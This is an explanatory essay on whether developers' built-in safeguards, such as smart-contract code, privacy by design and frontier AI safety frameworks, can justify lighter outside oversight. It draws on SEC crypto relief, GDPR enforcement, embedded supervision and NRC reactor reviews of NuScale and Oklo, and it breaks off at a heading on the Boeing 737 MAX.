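# When developers argue that built-in safeguards should replace outside oversight

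## What built-in safeguards and outside oversight are

In the United States, a business that carries out securities trades for other people must register as a broker with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. Registration brings inspections, record-keeping and rules on the treatment of customers. Companies that run websites for trading crypto assets have argued that they should not have to register because their software lets customers keep their own assets, choose the terms of each trade and send the order themselves, so the company never has customer money to lose. The venture capital firm a16z and the DeFi Education Fund, a lobby group, asked the SEC for protection on this basis in 2025. On 13 April 2026 the SEC's staff accepted much of the argument in a statement reprinted in full in Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User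 Interfaces* (2026). The staff will not object to an unregistered website that meets twelve conditions. Among other things, its fee must not depend on which asset or trading venue the customer picks, outsiders must be able to verify the parameters on which the software runs, and a prominent notice must tell customers that the SEC does not regulate the service.

The companies are making a substitution claim, which is the argument that a built-in safeguard justifies removing or lightening a particular form of outside oversight. A built-in safeguard is a protection that the developer makes and runs as part of a product's design or operation, such as a limit in the code, encryption, or the refusals trained into an AI model. Outside oversight is checking and enforcement by someone the developer does not control, such as a regulator, a court, a licensed auditor or an independent evaluator. A safety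 team inside the company does not count, however diligent, because its employer can overrule it.

A developer who makes a substitution claim is claiming more than that the product is safe. The claim depends on the residual risk, which is the harm still expected with the safeguard in place, and on how much of that harm the oversight would prevent. Strong encryption, for example, is no reason to drop a rule against misleading advertising, because it does not stop a company from misleading its customers.

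### Smart contracts, personal data and frontier AI

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly, so that no single operator can rewrite it. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that carries out transactions automatically, and decentralized finance (DeFi) means trading, lending and payment services that smart contracts run in place of a bank or broker. One common design is the automated market maker, a contract that holds a pool of two assets, sets the price by formula and completes trades without approval from anyone at a company. In the simplest version, each trade must leave the product of the two quantities in the pool unchanged, fees aside. If the pool holds 100 units of each asset, a trader who pays in 25 units of the first receives 20 of the second, since 125 × 80 equals 100 × 100.

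Most people reach such a contract through a web interface. The user enters what to buy or sell, how much and at what price, and the interface converts this into a command that the blockchain can process. The user signs the command with a wallet, software that holds their private keys, and sends it. The interface may also show prices, network fees and possible routes for the trade, and its operator usually takes a fixed percentage. The contract is separate from the interface, so it can keep running if the website closes, and other websites can connect to it.

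That separation causes trouble for financial regulators, who mostly supervise intermediaries, such as banks, that check their own customers. One answer is compliance by code, which means writing a legal requirement into the software so that a forbidden transaction cannot go through. Charoenwong, Soni and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Compliance*, compared this approach with four others, including direct regulation and supervision through intermediaries. They judged it very expensive to design and very cheap to run, though they did not measure these costs. They found its weak points to be software flaws and the outside data feeds that contracts rely on. Code on a blockchain is also hard to change when legal rules change, and a fully automatic refusal leaves no official to hear an objection. They recommend automating clear and stable rules and keeping human oversight for decisions that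 depend on context.

Data companies rely on a different safeguard. They break the link between a record and a person. Pseudonymising a record means replacing the name and other direct identifiers with a code and keeping its key separately, under protection. Anyone with the key can restore the name. Data are anonymised only when nobody can reasonably tie them to a person, and deleting names rarely achieves that, since a birth date, a postcode and a diagnosis may together point to one patient. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law (reproduced by activeMind.legal), the test depends on the means someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the available technology. The answer can differ between holders of the same data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators,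 gives an example in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, a consultation draft published in July 2026. A hospital sends extracts from patient records to an independent research institute. The extracts may be anonymous in the institute's hands even if the hospital can still identify the patients. If the institute were working on the hospital's behalf, the hospital's ability to identify the patients would decide the matter for both.

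In AI, the main document is the frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose models of the day. METR, an evaluation organisation, introduced the concept in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies. A typical framework starts from a capability threshold. For example, Anthropic's policy at the time set one at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company tests its models against the threshold, usually before release and sometimes during training. Once a model reaches it, the company must secure the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy, and restrict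 what users can obtain from the model. If those protections are not ready, the company holds back the release or halts development.

All twelve frameworks describe protections for released models, but METR found capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to test in a way that brings out a model's full abilities in only seven. All twelve address accountability, which can come from a company's board or an outside reviewer. The company normally writes the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the result is acceptable.

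### The grades of relief

Relief is whatever a regulator gives up in return for a safeguard. A developer gets the most relief by falling outside the law's scope. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so a company that successfully anonymises its records has no further duties under that law for those records. The company generally decides for itself whether the data is anonymous, and a regulator may learn of a mistake only after someone has identified the people in the data.

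A conditional exemption leaves the law in force but lifts part of it for firms that meet certain conditions. The SEC issued one on 17 September 2026 for venues that use automated market makers to trade tokenized shares, which are blockchain tokens that represent ordinary listed shares. WilmerHale's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives* (2026) explains that qualifying venues fall outside the legal definition of an exchange for five years, and certain firms that supply them with shares fall outside the definition of a dealer. The venues must still admit only verified users, and Morrison Foerster's *MoFo's Financial Markets & Innovation #31* (2026) lists further conditions: limits on trading volume, public transaction data, technology safeguards and a right of objection for the company that issued the shares. The exemption also lets the SEC observe this kind of trading before it writes permanent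 rules.

A safe harbor protects a firm from liability or registration if it meets stated conditions, and in practice it overlaps with the conditional exemption. Law360's *SEC Proposes Long-Awaited Crypto Offering Exemptions* describes a safe harbor, proposed in August 2026, under which some crypto projects could eventually be freed from all their securities-law obligations. The same proposal would exempt from registration offerings of up to $5 million over four years, according to WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026).

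The label "safe harbor" deserves some suspicion. Markets Media used it in a headline about the April statement on trading websites, but the staff only promised not to object. The Commission can intervene at any time, and the promise otherwise lapses after five years. Staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the derivatives regulator, made a comparable promise in September 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it covers software providers that hold no customer assets, generate no trading signals and have no discretion over how orders are routed or executed.

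A presumption of compliance leaves the legal duty in place but shifts the burden of proof. Under European product law, for instance, a manufacturer that follows a recognised technical standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In a lighter tier, the firm remains under supervision but has fewer duties. Similarly, but on a small scale, Article 34 of the GDPR exempts a company from notifying each person affected by a breach if the data was properly encrypted, though its other obligations continue.

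American developers can also ask Congress for a federal law that overrides state laws, as AI companies have done. A strict federal law would mainly spare developers from duplicate rules, but a weak one would end state enforcement and put little in its place. Either would be the hardest form of relief to reverse if the safeguard failed, because Congress would have to repeal it, whereas a regulator's staff can withdraw a letter.

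### Where the ideas come from

Joel Reidenberg, a law professor at Fordham University, argued in *Lex Informatica* (1998) that the design of a network imposes rules on its users much as law does, and that governments should therefore try to influence technical standards as well as pass laws. Lawrence Lessig made the idea famous in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), which described code as a force that regulates behaviour alongside law, markets and social norms. Lessig worried that programmers were acquiring a power like that of legislators, and that the public had no comparable way of holding them to account. People sometimes quote the slogan "code is law" as if good code made law unnecessary, which is close to the opposite of his concern.

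Engineers had by then been working on the problem for some time. The *Preliminary Opinion on privacy by design* (2018) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, traces research on privacy technology back to David Chaum and others who worked on anonymous communications and transactions. Ann Cavoukian, then Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario, coined the term "privacy by design" in the 1990s for building data protection into a system from the start instead of adding it later. Her *Privacy by Design* sets out seven principles and says that compliance with regulation alone cannot assure the future of privacy. Cavoukian was herself a regulator, and her principles included transparency subject to independent verification, so this should not be read as a case against regulation. A paper from the Ontario commissioner's office has a section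 on enforcement and an appendix on how privacy by design might look as part of a legal framework.

Scholars of regulation reached a related position by studying factories, mines and food plants. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes its own rules and polices itself day to day. A regulator approves the rules or sends them back, and the state can punish breaches. In a 2003 article, Cary Coglianese and David Lazer used the term management-based regulation for laws that require firms to study their own hazards and plan controls for them. They thought this suited industries where firms differ too much for one technical rule and the regulator cannot easily measure the harm. Both theories give the developer a lot of freedom to choose safeguards, but someone outside can still reject its plan or penalise it.

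Much current technology regulation follows this pattern. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) examined UK rules on online platforms and financial services, data protection law and the EU's AI Act. They found the same stages in all of them: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and improve. They also saw a weakness where firms use AI systems that act on their own, because the company that built the model has much of the knowledge those firms would need. Microsoft, which sells such systems, funded the research, but this finding does not favor developers, since it is a reason to bring them under regulation.

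### Article 25 of the GDPR

Privacy by design became an enforceable duty across the EU in May 2018, under Article 25 of the GDPR. The article applies to controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to process personal data. They must adopt suitable technical and organisational measures, such as pseudonymisation, both when they plan the processing and while it runs. By default, they may process only the data they need for each purpose.

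Article 25 does not release controllers from their other obligations. The EDPS described it as a complement to Article 24, which makes the controller responsible for complying with the whole regulation and for being able to demonstrate it. The EDPB's *Guidelines 4/2019 on Article 25 Data Protection by Design and by Default* (2020) add that privacy-enhancing technology does not necessarily satisfy Article 25 by itself, and that cost can influence which measure a controller chooses but cannot justify choosing none. A certificate counts as evidence of compliance, but its holder must keep checking, and a measure that was once adequate may become inadequate as technology changes. Good design can reduce a fine, since authorities must consider a controller's safeguards when they set a penalty.

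Regulators have enforced the article in this spirit. In *Unlocking Data Protection By Design & By Default*, Michelakaki and Barros Vale (2023) analysed 82 decisions by data protection authorities and ten court rulings from before March 2023. They chose the cases they considered most important, so the collection shows what authorities looked for but not how often controllers fail. Staff training and frequent vulnerability tests mattered as much as encryption, and in one Polish case the breach included a failure to audit a contractor. Most authorities were reluctant to say which measure would have been good enough, so developers have no fixed technical target to point to.

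Article 25 binds controllers but not the companies that develop the products controllers use, which the EDPS called a serious limitation. The GDPR only encourages those developers to take data protection into account. This matters when developers argue that built-in safeguards should replace outside oversight, because a software company that advertises privacy by design may be describing a duty that the law places on its customers.

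Pseudonymisation and anonymisation are superficially similar, but the GDPR treats them in opposite ways. A hospital that pseudonymises its records has fulfilled part of its duty but remains under supervision, because anyone who obtains the key can still identify the patients. If it truly anonymises the records, the GDPR no longer applies, because no patient can be identified. Legislators who require a safeguard have judged that it reduces a risk, not that the remaining risk can go unsupervised. The same holds for California's Senate Bill 53, which, in the passage METR quotes, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it.

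## The developers' case and how to weigh it

Developers make four main arguments for replacing outside oversight with built-in safeguards: the design has removed the risk, so the rule has no purpose; code enforces rules better than inspectors do; outside oversight would damage the safeguard; and developers know the technology better than officials, whose rules quickly go out of date. A developer can be right about one of these points and wrong about the others. Even when an argument is good, the regulator has to weigh the remaining risk against the burden of oversight.

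### The design removes the risk

Brian Brooks ran the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, and then became chief executive of the crypto exchange Binance.US. In *Don’t fear ‘DeFi’*, Brooks (2021) argued that financial regulation mostly targets human failings such as fraud, self-dealing, discrimination and insider trading. A banker may tip off a friend or lie to an examiner, but a program has no self-interest, and an examiner can read open-source code more easily than question someone with a reason to lie. If nobody can commit an offence, a rule against it costs money without preventing anything.

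Where the premise holds, this is a good argument. A rule that brokers must keep customers' money in separate accounts is unnecessary if the money never leaves the customers' own wallets. Brooks conceded that criminals could still launder money through DeFi, that a badly written lending algorithm could still disadvantage creditworthy minority applicants, and that volatile tokens made risk disclosure especially important. He did not conclude that DeFi needs no rules. While still in office, he had called for restrictions on the technology itself instead of rules for the people who operate it, according to The Block's *Brian Brooks says 'antiquated rules' need updates for a future of DeFi*.

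The best reply is that people write the programs. In February 2023 the US Department of Justice indicted the founders of Forsage, an investment platform built on smart contracts, over an alleged $340 million Ponzi scheme. Anyone could read the code, but *Regulating DeFi Platforms* (Fletcher, Martinez and Schwarcz, 2026) recounts that investors did not realize it paid earlier participants with later participants' money and sent a portion to the founders. The founders also allegedly tampered with the contracts while presenting the platform as decentralized. Brooks was writing about "properly decentralized" systems, but Forsage's investors had nobody to tell them that the platform was not one.

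Some DeFi developers accept the point. Luongo (2023), who runs the crypto company Thesis, would gladly replace the SEC with code but thinks this is impossible because people cause the crises, as they did at the failed exchange FTX. Luongo expects the regulators' role to shrink but not disappear as the technology matures.

Banks and brokers also keep records, check customers' identities and give supervisors someone to question. Fletcher and colleagues point out that removing these middlemen removes all of those functions. It can also create new risks. On many blockchains, whoever assembles transactions into a block can choose their order, and can profit by, for example, buying just ahead of a large purchase. The *EBA ESMA DeFi factsheet* (2025), from the European Union's banking and securities authorities, puts the profits from such reordering on the Ethereum blockchain at between $1.1 billion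 and $3 billion since 2020, and says that it shifts wealth away from ordinary users. The European Central Bank has a related concern that when firms split up payments, crypto services and non-bank lending and then rebundle them, supervisors can miss the risks that connect the pieces, and capital requirements may end up too low.

Regulators often answer developers with the principle that the same activity should face the same rules. The SEC (2023), for example, reiterated that its existing rules apply to platforms that trade crypto securities, including DeFi systems. This principle stops a firm from gaining an advantage by moving a risky business onto new technology, but it does not refute Brooks's argument that the activity no longer carries the same risk. Auer (2019), in *Embedded supervision*, prefers "same risk, same rules", which makes the dispute a factual one about whether the risk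 has changed. Under that principle, a platform that never holds customers' money has a good case for relief from custody rules, but not holding the money does not justify relief from rules on disclosure or money laundering.

### Code enforces the rules better than inspectors

Raphael Auer wrote the paper as an economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution owned by central banks, and revised it in 2022. Auer distinguishes regulation, which is writing the rules, from supervision, which is enforcing them, and proposes to automate much of supervision. Banks now compile reports from millions of transactions, which is expensive and still leaves gaps. When Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, the world's major financial institutions could not work out their total exposure to its many subsidiaries. In a market that runs on a blockchain, the ledger already contains such information,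 so a supervisor could read it there, an approach Auer calls embedded supervision.

The proposal assumes a permissioned ledger, where some authority decides who may take part. When two banks trade, the ledger stores the terms, the digital signatures and references to any outside data on which payments depend, such as an exchange rate or a credit rating. Programmers call a source of such data an oracle. Each entry also lists the authorities that may see it. The supervisor's software reads the entries open to it and calculates whether a bank complies. To check a capital requirement, it adds up what the bank has lent and borrowed, applies the risk weight the rules assign to each type of asset, and compares the result with the bank's capital. Cryptographic methods can give the supervisor verified totals without revealing the individual trades.

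All of this depends on the ledger being accurate, and storing a false record on many computers does not make it accurate. In Auer's model, outside verifiers approve each block of contracts and put up money, which they lose if anyone later reverses the block. Anyone losing on a contract has a motive to bribe them to reverse it. Auer treats a transaction as final once the verifiers stand to lose at least as much as anyone could gain by undoing it. As an invented example, suppose a block holds 100 contracts, each of which could cost the losing side up to $1 million, and 90 are still open one block later. The losers could gain up to $90 million from a reversal, so the verifiers must have at least $90 million at stake for the block to be final.

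Supervision raises that figure, because a reversal would now also help a bank hide a breach. In Auer's example, a bank that could have financed a loss with debt at 2% must raise equity at 6% to satisfy the supervisor. Each $1 million of loss then costs the bank another $40,000, and the verifiers of the 90 open contracts need another $3.6 million at stake. Users pay for this through higher fees, which is why Auer calls embedded supervision "no free lunch". The supervisor can avoid this expense by applying the capital requirement a few blocks after each trade. By then some contracts have settled but the verifiers' money is still locked up, so the block has more protection than it needs and the supervisor can rely on the surplus.

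None of this helps a developer who wants to do without a supervisor. The code takes over collecting and checking data, but the supervisor keeps the authority to act on it. Only the legal system can guarantee that a token for a house transfers ownership of the house, and someone has to vouch for the oracles. Directors stay responsible for compliance, partly because their bank may also trade in markets that the ledger does not cover. Auer also expects complicated disputes to need a legal procedure.

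Trials so far fit that division of labour. For the European Commission's *Embedded supervision of decentralized finance* (2025), the consultancy IBM Promontory built software to collect ledger data and studied eight DeFi protocols. A newsletter summary of the same title reports that the ledgers gave real-time access to core transaction data. But the data were more limited than in traditional finance, there were no common standards, and wallets were pseudonymous. During the project, disputes among the developers of one protocol, the insurance service Unslashed, led to the shutdown of its website. A supervisor who watched only transactions would probably have had no warning of the shutdown.

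Bermuda's financial regulator has tested code that can block transactions as well as report them. The Bermuda Monetary Authority (2025) wanted to monitor the market in real time without adding to firms' reporting burden. Chainlink (2026), a blockchain data company that took part, announced that the trial had succeeded. The code blocked transactions when a token's issuer lacked an identity credential or when reserves fell below a threshold, and monitoring software raised alerts within half a second. An independent fund administrator supplied the reserve figures, so the system did not rely on the issuer's word. But the trial ran on test networks with no real money at risk, and the favourable account comes from companies that sell the technology. The next phase is to enforce licensing through the code, which would still need a regulator to grant the licences.

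Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, make a similar case about AI. Developers change their systems so often that a human assessment may be out of date by the time it is finished. Marino and Lane propose two programs, an "Inspector" that compares the system with the law and a "Mechanic" that fixes any violations, for example by filtering a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then runs again. The most serious error is a false finding of compliance, because no repair follows. The Inspector can easily make that error if it lacks relevant facts. Many of those facts come from outside data suppliers, and nobody can yet reliably verify their statements remotely. Marino and Lane see some benefit in letting an independent auditor or a regulator run the Inspector, although an outsider might have too little access to the system to identify what the Mechanic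 should fix.

Better enforcement does not settle who is responsible for harm. A court cannot question a program or order it to pay damages. Developers can partly answer this objection by building compensation into the product. Members of Nexus Mutual, another protocol in the Commission's study, contribute to a pool that pays claims for losses such as smart contract failures. But people must still fund the pool and decide what it covers, and it does not compensate victims who never joined. The objection is therefore a strong reason to keep some person or company legally liable, but a weaker reason to keep licensing or routine inspection, which do not compensate anyone either.

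### Outside oversight would damage the safeguard

Some safeguards work because no company has access to what they protect. If a messaging company cannot read its users' messages, a thief who breaks into the company cannot read them either. If a law made the company keep a spare key for investigators, the thief could steal that key. The equivalent in DeFi is a design in which no company holds customers' assets or can alter their trades. A rule that requires a responsible operator may force the developer to create an operator that customers then have to trust.

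SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce made this argument in 2023, when the agency was proposing to widen the legal definition of an exchange. In her dissent, *Rendering Innovation Kaput* (Peirce, 2023), she accused her colleagues of seeking to "force centralization". At the SEC meeting on the proposal, she said compliance could make a system significantly less decentralized and asked how that would benefit the American public (Wright, 2023, *SEC targets DeFi in vote to revisit proposal*).

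This argument deserves more attention than the others because, if it is right, oversight lowers the protection that people already have. But it applies only to oversight that needs a point of control. An independent reviewer can examine code before release without gaining the power to move anyone's money, and a supervisor can read encrypted totals as Auer describes. Fletcher and colleagues want regulators to require compliance safeguards in a platform's design and to hold the people who build, operate and maintain it accountable. Making a builder liable does not put a new middleman into each trade. A developer who objects on this ground should therefore have to name the duty that would do the damage and explain how, and should have no objection to the other duties.

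The premise that these systems have no middleman also needs checking, since a rule cannot force a middleman into a system that already has one. Auer observed in 2022 that crypto trading mostly took place on centralised exchanges, and that even systems designed to be decentralised tend to become concentrated. Supporters of lighter rules have said much the same. *DeFi Self-Regulation*, a proposal from the blockchain trade association INATBA by Rajan, Mathonet and colleagues, defines "true DeFi" so strictly that, by their own account, very few existing systems qualify.

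### Builders know the technology better

Rajan and colleagues want the industry to set and enforce its own standards in areas such as security audits, real-time financial reporting and governance. They argue that traditional financial rules fit DeFi badly, that an industry can revise its standards as the technology changes, and that protocols meeting those standards should face fewer controls. Their argument has considerable merit. The people who designed a system usually understand its weak points before officials do, and a technique required by law may be the wrong one a few years later. Badly fitting rules can also be expensive. Marino and Lane cite an estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could account for up to 17% of the total cost of an AI system.

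However, rules do not have to age as fast as technology. Auer would keep them technology-neutral and let the methods of supervision change. For example, a requirement that the issuer of a stablecoin, a token meant to hold a steady value, keep enough assets to back every coin does not depend on how the ledger works. The precedents INATBA cites involve public authorities. The SEC supervises FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, and the Swiss Bankers Association works alongside the national regulator. Both are good examples of using an industry's expertise, but neither shows that an industry can manage without outside oversight.

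Developers' expertise does not remove their conflict of interest. A developer that judges its own safeguard adequate saves the cost of oversight and may reach the market sooner. Rajan and colleagues say that the collapse of "so-called" decentralized protocols through fraud or operational failure should inform best practice but not motivate regulation. If a protocol that fails is deemed never to have been truly decentralized, hardly any failure can count against the industry's case. The conflict of interest is a reason to have someone who gains nothing from the developer's verdict check it, although it does not prove the developer wrong, and developers lose customers and reputation when their products fail. Auer takes the same precaution with banks by assuming that they will falsify the ledger whenever doing so is profitable.

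Even when a developer is honest, its safeguard and its own review can fail for the same reason. A team that has overlooked a kind of attack will build a safeguard that does not stop it and write tests that do not cover it. Suppose the safeguard alone would stop 95% of the harm and the review alone would catch 80%. If the two fail independently, 1% of the harm remains. If the review misses everything the safeguard misses, 5% remains. An outside reviewer helps only to the extent that it brings different methods and data, so a regulator that only rereads the developer's test results will miss what the developer missed.

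### Comparing the remaining harm with the cost of oversight

Suppose the regulator accepts that a safeguard works well but not perfectly. Let *h* be the harm to expect over a year with neither protection, *s* the share of it that the safeguard stops, *o* the share of the remainder that oversight stops, and *c* the yearly cost of oversight in the same units. The safeguard leaves *h*(1 − *s*), and oversight prevents a share *o* of that. Oversight is therefore worth keeping if

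*h*(1 − *s*)*o* > *c*

The figures below are for a hypothetical product and assume that *h* = 1,000, *o* = 0.6 and *c* = 20.

| Share the safeguard stops (*s*) | Harm it leaves | Harm oversight prevents | Gain from oversight after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| 0.95 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 0.967 | 33 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 6 | −14 |

Outside oversight should stay if the built-in safeguard stops 95% of harm, but it could go if the safeguard stops 99%, because the weaker safeguard lets through five times as much harm. The break-even point is about 96.7%, where the harm that oversight prevents equals the burden it imposes.

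A wrong figure for *s* can lead to a large loss. If a developer claims 0.99 and the truth is 0.90, a regulator that drops the oversight saves 20 but allows 60 of harm that the oversight would have prevented, a net loss of 40. If the developer is right, keeping the oversight results in a net loss of only 14. A regulator that is sure one of these two figures is correct should drop the oversight only if it is more than about 74% confident in 0.99.

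The formula also treats *s* as fixed, although a safeguard may deteriorate once nobody outside is checking it. At 0.99, the total burden with oversight is 24 (4 in remaining harm and 20 in costs). Without oversight, the burden is 10 if *s* stays at 0.99, but it exceeds 24 once *s* falls below 0.976. A decline of 1.5 percentage points would therefore be enough to make removing oversight the worse choice.

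Rare disasters cause a further difficulty because they account for most of the average harm but seldom appear in the record. An expected harm of 1,000 a year might come from one loss of 100,000 about once a century. Even with no safeguard, about nine decades in ten would then pass without a disaster, so a developer who points to ten clean years has shown very little about *s*. When the loss comes, it may be far more than the developer can pay.

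The costs and the harms fall on different people. If the developer pays for oversight and users suffer the remaining harm, then ending oversight at *s* = 0.95 saves the developer 20 and costs the users 30. The developer therefore has a reason to ask for relief even when it causes a net loss. Costs also differ between firms. In Auer's figures, compliance takes a larger share of expenses at small American banks than at bigger ones, so a duty that adds little to a large company's expenses may keep a small competitor out of the market. Auer suggests that supervisors publish free, open-source monitoring tools, which would lower *c* for small firms without exempting them from the rules.

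## Setting the standard of proof: what reactor and aircraft regulators asked for

A regulator checking a claim that a safeguard stops 99% of the harm must decide three things before looking at the evidence. The first is the burden of proof, which determines who loses if the evidence is missing or unclear. The second is the threshold, the result that counts as safe enough. The third is what kind of evidence to accept, such as a calculation, a laboratory test or a record of past use.

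If developers and officials make these choices after seeing the results, each can pick the answer that suits them. A developer whose product fails one test can argue that a different test matters more, and an official who dislikes the product can always ask for another study. Setting the standard in advance also helps the developer, who learns how much proof is enough before paying for it.

After *n* independent trials without a failure, a statistician can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing from experience alone that an accident happens less than once in 10 million years of operation would therefore take about 30 million accident-free years. Nuclear engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which splits an accident into steps that happen often enough to measure. For example, a pipe might break once in 1,000 years, the main cooling valve might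 then fail to open one time in 1,000, and the backup might fail one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three coincide once in 100 million years. If whatever jams the valve always disables the backup too, they coincide once in a million years.

### NuScale's smaller emergency zone

An American nuclear plant must have plans to protect people within about ten miles, for instance by evacuating them. The distance comes from a 1978 study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors. The study covered accidents at large reactors as severe as a melted core and the failure of the containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material. NuScale, an Oregon company that designs small reactors, wanted a smaller zone. In a press release, NuScale (2022) cited its design's "unparalleled safety" as the reason.

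A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its fission products continue to decay. Most plants remove this heat with pumps, which need electricity. When the 2011 tsunami cut the power at Fukushima in Japan, three cores melted. NuScale's reactor uses passive cooling, which relies on gravity and convection instead of pumps. Hot water rises from the core, cools, becomes denser and sinks back. Each reactor sits inside a steel vessel in a large pool. If the power fails, valves open without electricity and the heat passes into the pool. A small reactor also holds less radioactive material than a large one, which World Nuclear News' *US regulator approves methodology for SMR emergency planning* cites as another reason to expect a smaller emergency planning zone.

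NuScale proposed a method of calculating the zone rather than asking the NRC to accept passive cooling as sufficient proof. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Safety Evaluation for NuScale Topical Report, TR-0915-17772* (2022) describes the method. The user first lists the accidents to consider, including the standard accidents in the plant's safety analysis, other releases such as those from spent fuel that loses its cooling, and any sequence, except those caused by earthquakes, that would damage the core more than once in 10 million years. In the invented example above, whether the accident made the list would depend on the assumption about the backup valve. The user then estimates how much radioactive material each accident would release and calculates the dose to people at various distances.

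The dose limit depends on the accident. For the standard accidents, and for severe ones in which the containment holds, it is 1 rem, a little more than an average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. If the containment fails or the release bypasses it, the limit is an acute dose of 200 rem, which is meant to substantially reduce early radiation injuries. The zone ends at the smallest distance at which every limit is met. If the three calculations gave 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 miles, the zone would extend 0.6 miles.

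The NRC's staff rejected part of an earlier version of NuScale's method, which left out earthquakes expected less than once in 100,000 years. The staff found that this would exclude severe accidents with large releases, which the ten-mile zone had taken into account. Earthquakes are also likely to account for most of the risk at a NuScale plant. NuScale changed the cut-off, and the staff devised their own way of checking the new one and attached eight conditions to the method. For example, a plant can use the cut-off only if the expected shaking stays within the limits of the certified design, and its owner must show this in the application and again for the finished plant before loading fuel.

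The review took almost seven years. The first version of NuScale's *Methodology for Establishing the Technical Basis for Plume Exposure Emergency Planning Zones* dates from December 2015, and the approved version dates from October 2022, according to NRC's *Topical Reports for the NuScale US460 Standard Design Approval*. The advisory committee, a panel of experts that reviews the staff's work, supported the approval. But it expected the staff to examine the risk assessment rigorously in any actual application, because several potentially significant items were still incomplete when the NRC approved the design.

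The NRC had approved a method for sizing the zone, not a particular size. Even the trade press has confused the two. After NRC staff accepted a similar method from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, World Nuclear News' *US regulators discuss smaller SMR emergency zones* carried a clarification that the NRC had not yet agreed to scale the zones to the risk.

The NRC's *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (2023) gave other developers a comparable route when it took effect on 18 December 2023. The rule covers reactors that produce up to 1,000 megawatts of heat per module, and new types that are not cooled by ordinary water. Large conventional reactors keep the ten-mile zone. Under the new rule, the zone is the area where the projected dose exceeds 1 rem over 96 hours and where people would need prompt protection planned in advance.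 Every applicant must use the same dose limit, so a developer can reduce the distance only as far as its own analysis supports. Operators must still show in drills that they can respond to an accident.

The NRC had previously dealt with small reactors through individual exemptions, which gave the public little opportunity to take part. Public comments improved the standard. Commenters asked what the draft rule meant by a "spectrum of credible accidents", and the final version instead requires applicants to consider how likely each accident is, how fast it develops, what it releases and how weather affects the release. The NRC expected the rule to save the industry and itself between $8 million and $15 million.

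### Oklo's missing accident analysis

Oklo, a Californian company, applied in March 2020 to build and run a reactor called Aurora in Idaho. Aurora would have produced about 1.5 megawatts of electricity and drawn heat from its core through heat pipes, sealed tubes in which a fluid evaporates at one end and condenses at the other. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC denies Oklo licence application*, this was the first time the NRC had accepted for review an application for a combined construction and operating licence for an advanced fission technology.

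Oklo's application had gaps from the start, so the NRC agreed to an unusual two-step review in which Oklo would fill them first. The NRC's *Denial of the Aurora Combined Operating License Application* (2022) describes two gaps that remained. One concerned the maximum credible accident, the worst event that the safety analysis treats as realistic. Oklo used its own method to choose this event but did not explain in enough detail how it reached its results.

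The other gap was safety classification, which sorts a plant's equipment by how much safety depends on it. Oklo asserted that Aurora needed no safety-related equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or retain radioactive material. This is about as strong as a substitution claim can be, since equipment outside the safety-related class avoids the strictest controls. Oklo might have been right, given how small the reactor was, but it had to show why, and the NRC's staff would not plan the rest of the review until they understood its explanation.

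The staff asked written questions, examined Oklo's internal documents and held public meetings. The technical review then paused for a long period at Oklo's request. In July 2021 the company submitted two reports on its methods. The staff found that they described concepts but gave no procedure that someone else could repeat. Revised versions in October added nothing substantial. The NRC denied the application on 6 January 2022, almost 22 months after Oklo filed it (NRC, 2022). It did not find that the reactor was unsafe, and it left Oklo free to apply again. Oklo bore the burden of proof, so the NRC could deny the application for missing information alone.

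Oklo went back to preliminary talks with the NRC later that year. In August 2025 the Department of Energy also selected it for a pilot programme in which the department, rather than the NRC, authorises new reactors. The department's job includes promoting nuclear power. Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly to keep promotion and regulation apart.

### Reactor licensing in 2025 and 2026

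The pilot programme was part of a wider push to speed up approvals. In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026. The 18-month deadline does not itself lower the standard of proof. The clock can stop when the applicant is at fault, so the NRC could still refuse an application with gaps like Oklo's. But the deadline puts pressure on reviews like NuScale's, in which the staff found a fault in the method itself and needed time to work out a remedy.

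Two other parts of the order could change what a developer has to prove. The NRC must reconsider its assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk, which could lead to looser dose limits. It must also create a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the military has already tested, and review only the risks that the earlier review did not address. If the earlier review was weak, the NRC would have little chance to correct it. The order could not by itself amend the 1-rem criterion for planning zones, because that criterion is in a regulation.

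NuScale continued to submit its evidence topic by topic. The NRC approved its methods for analysing loss-of-coolant and other accidents in May 2025. In July, NuScale (2025) asked for approval of its plans for staffing an emergency response. So in mid-2025 the NRC was still reviewing methods in detail. The clearest change was in how long it could take and whose earlier findings it had to accept.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

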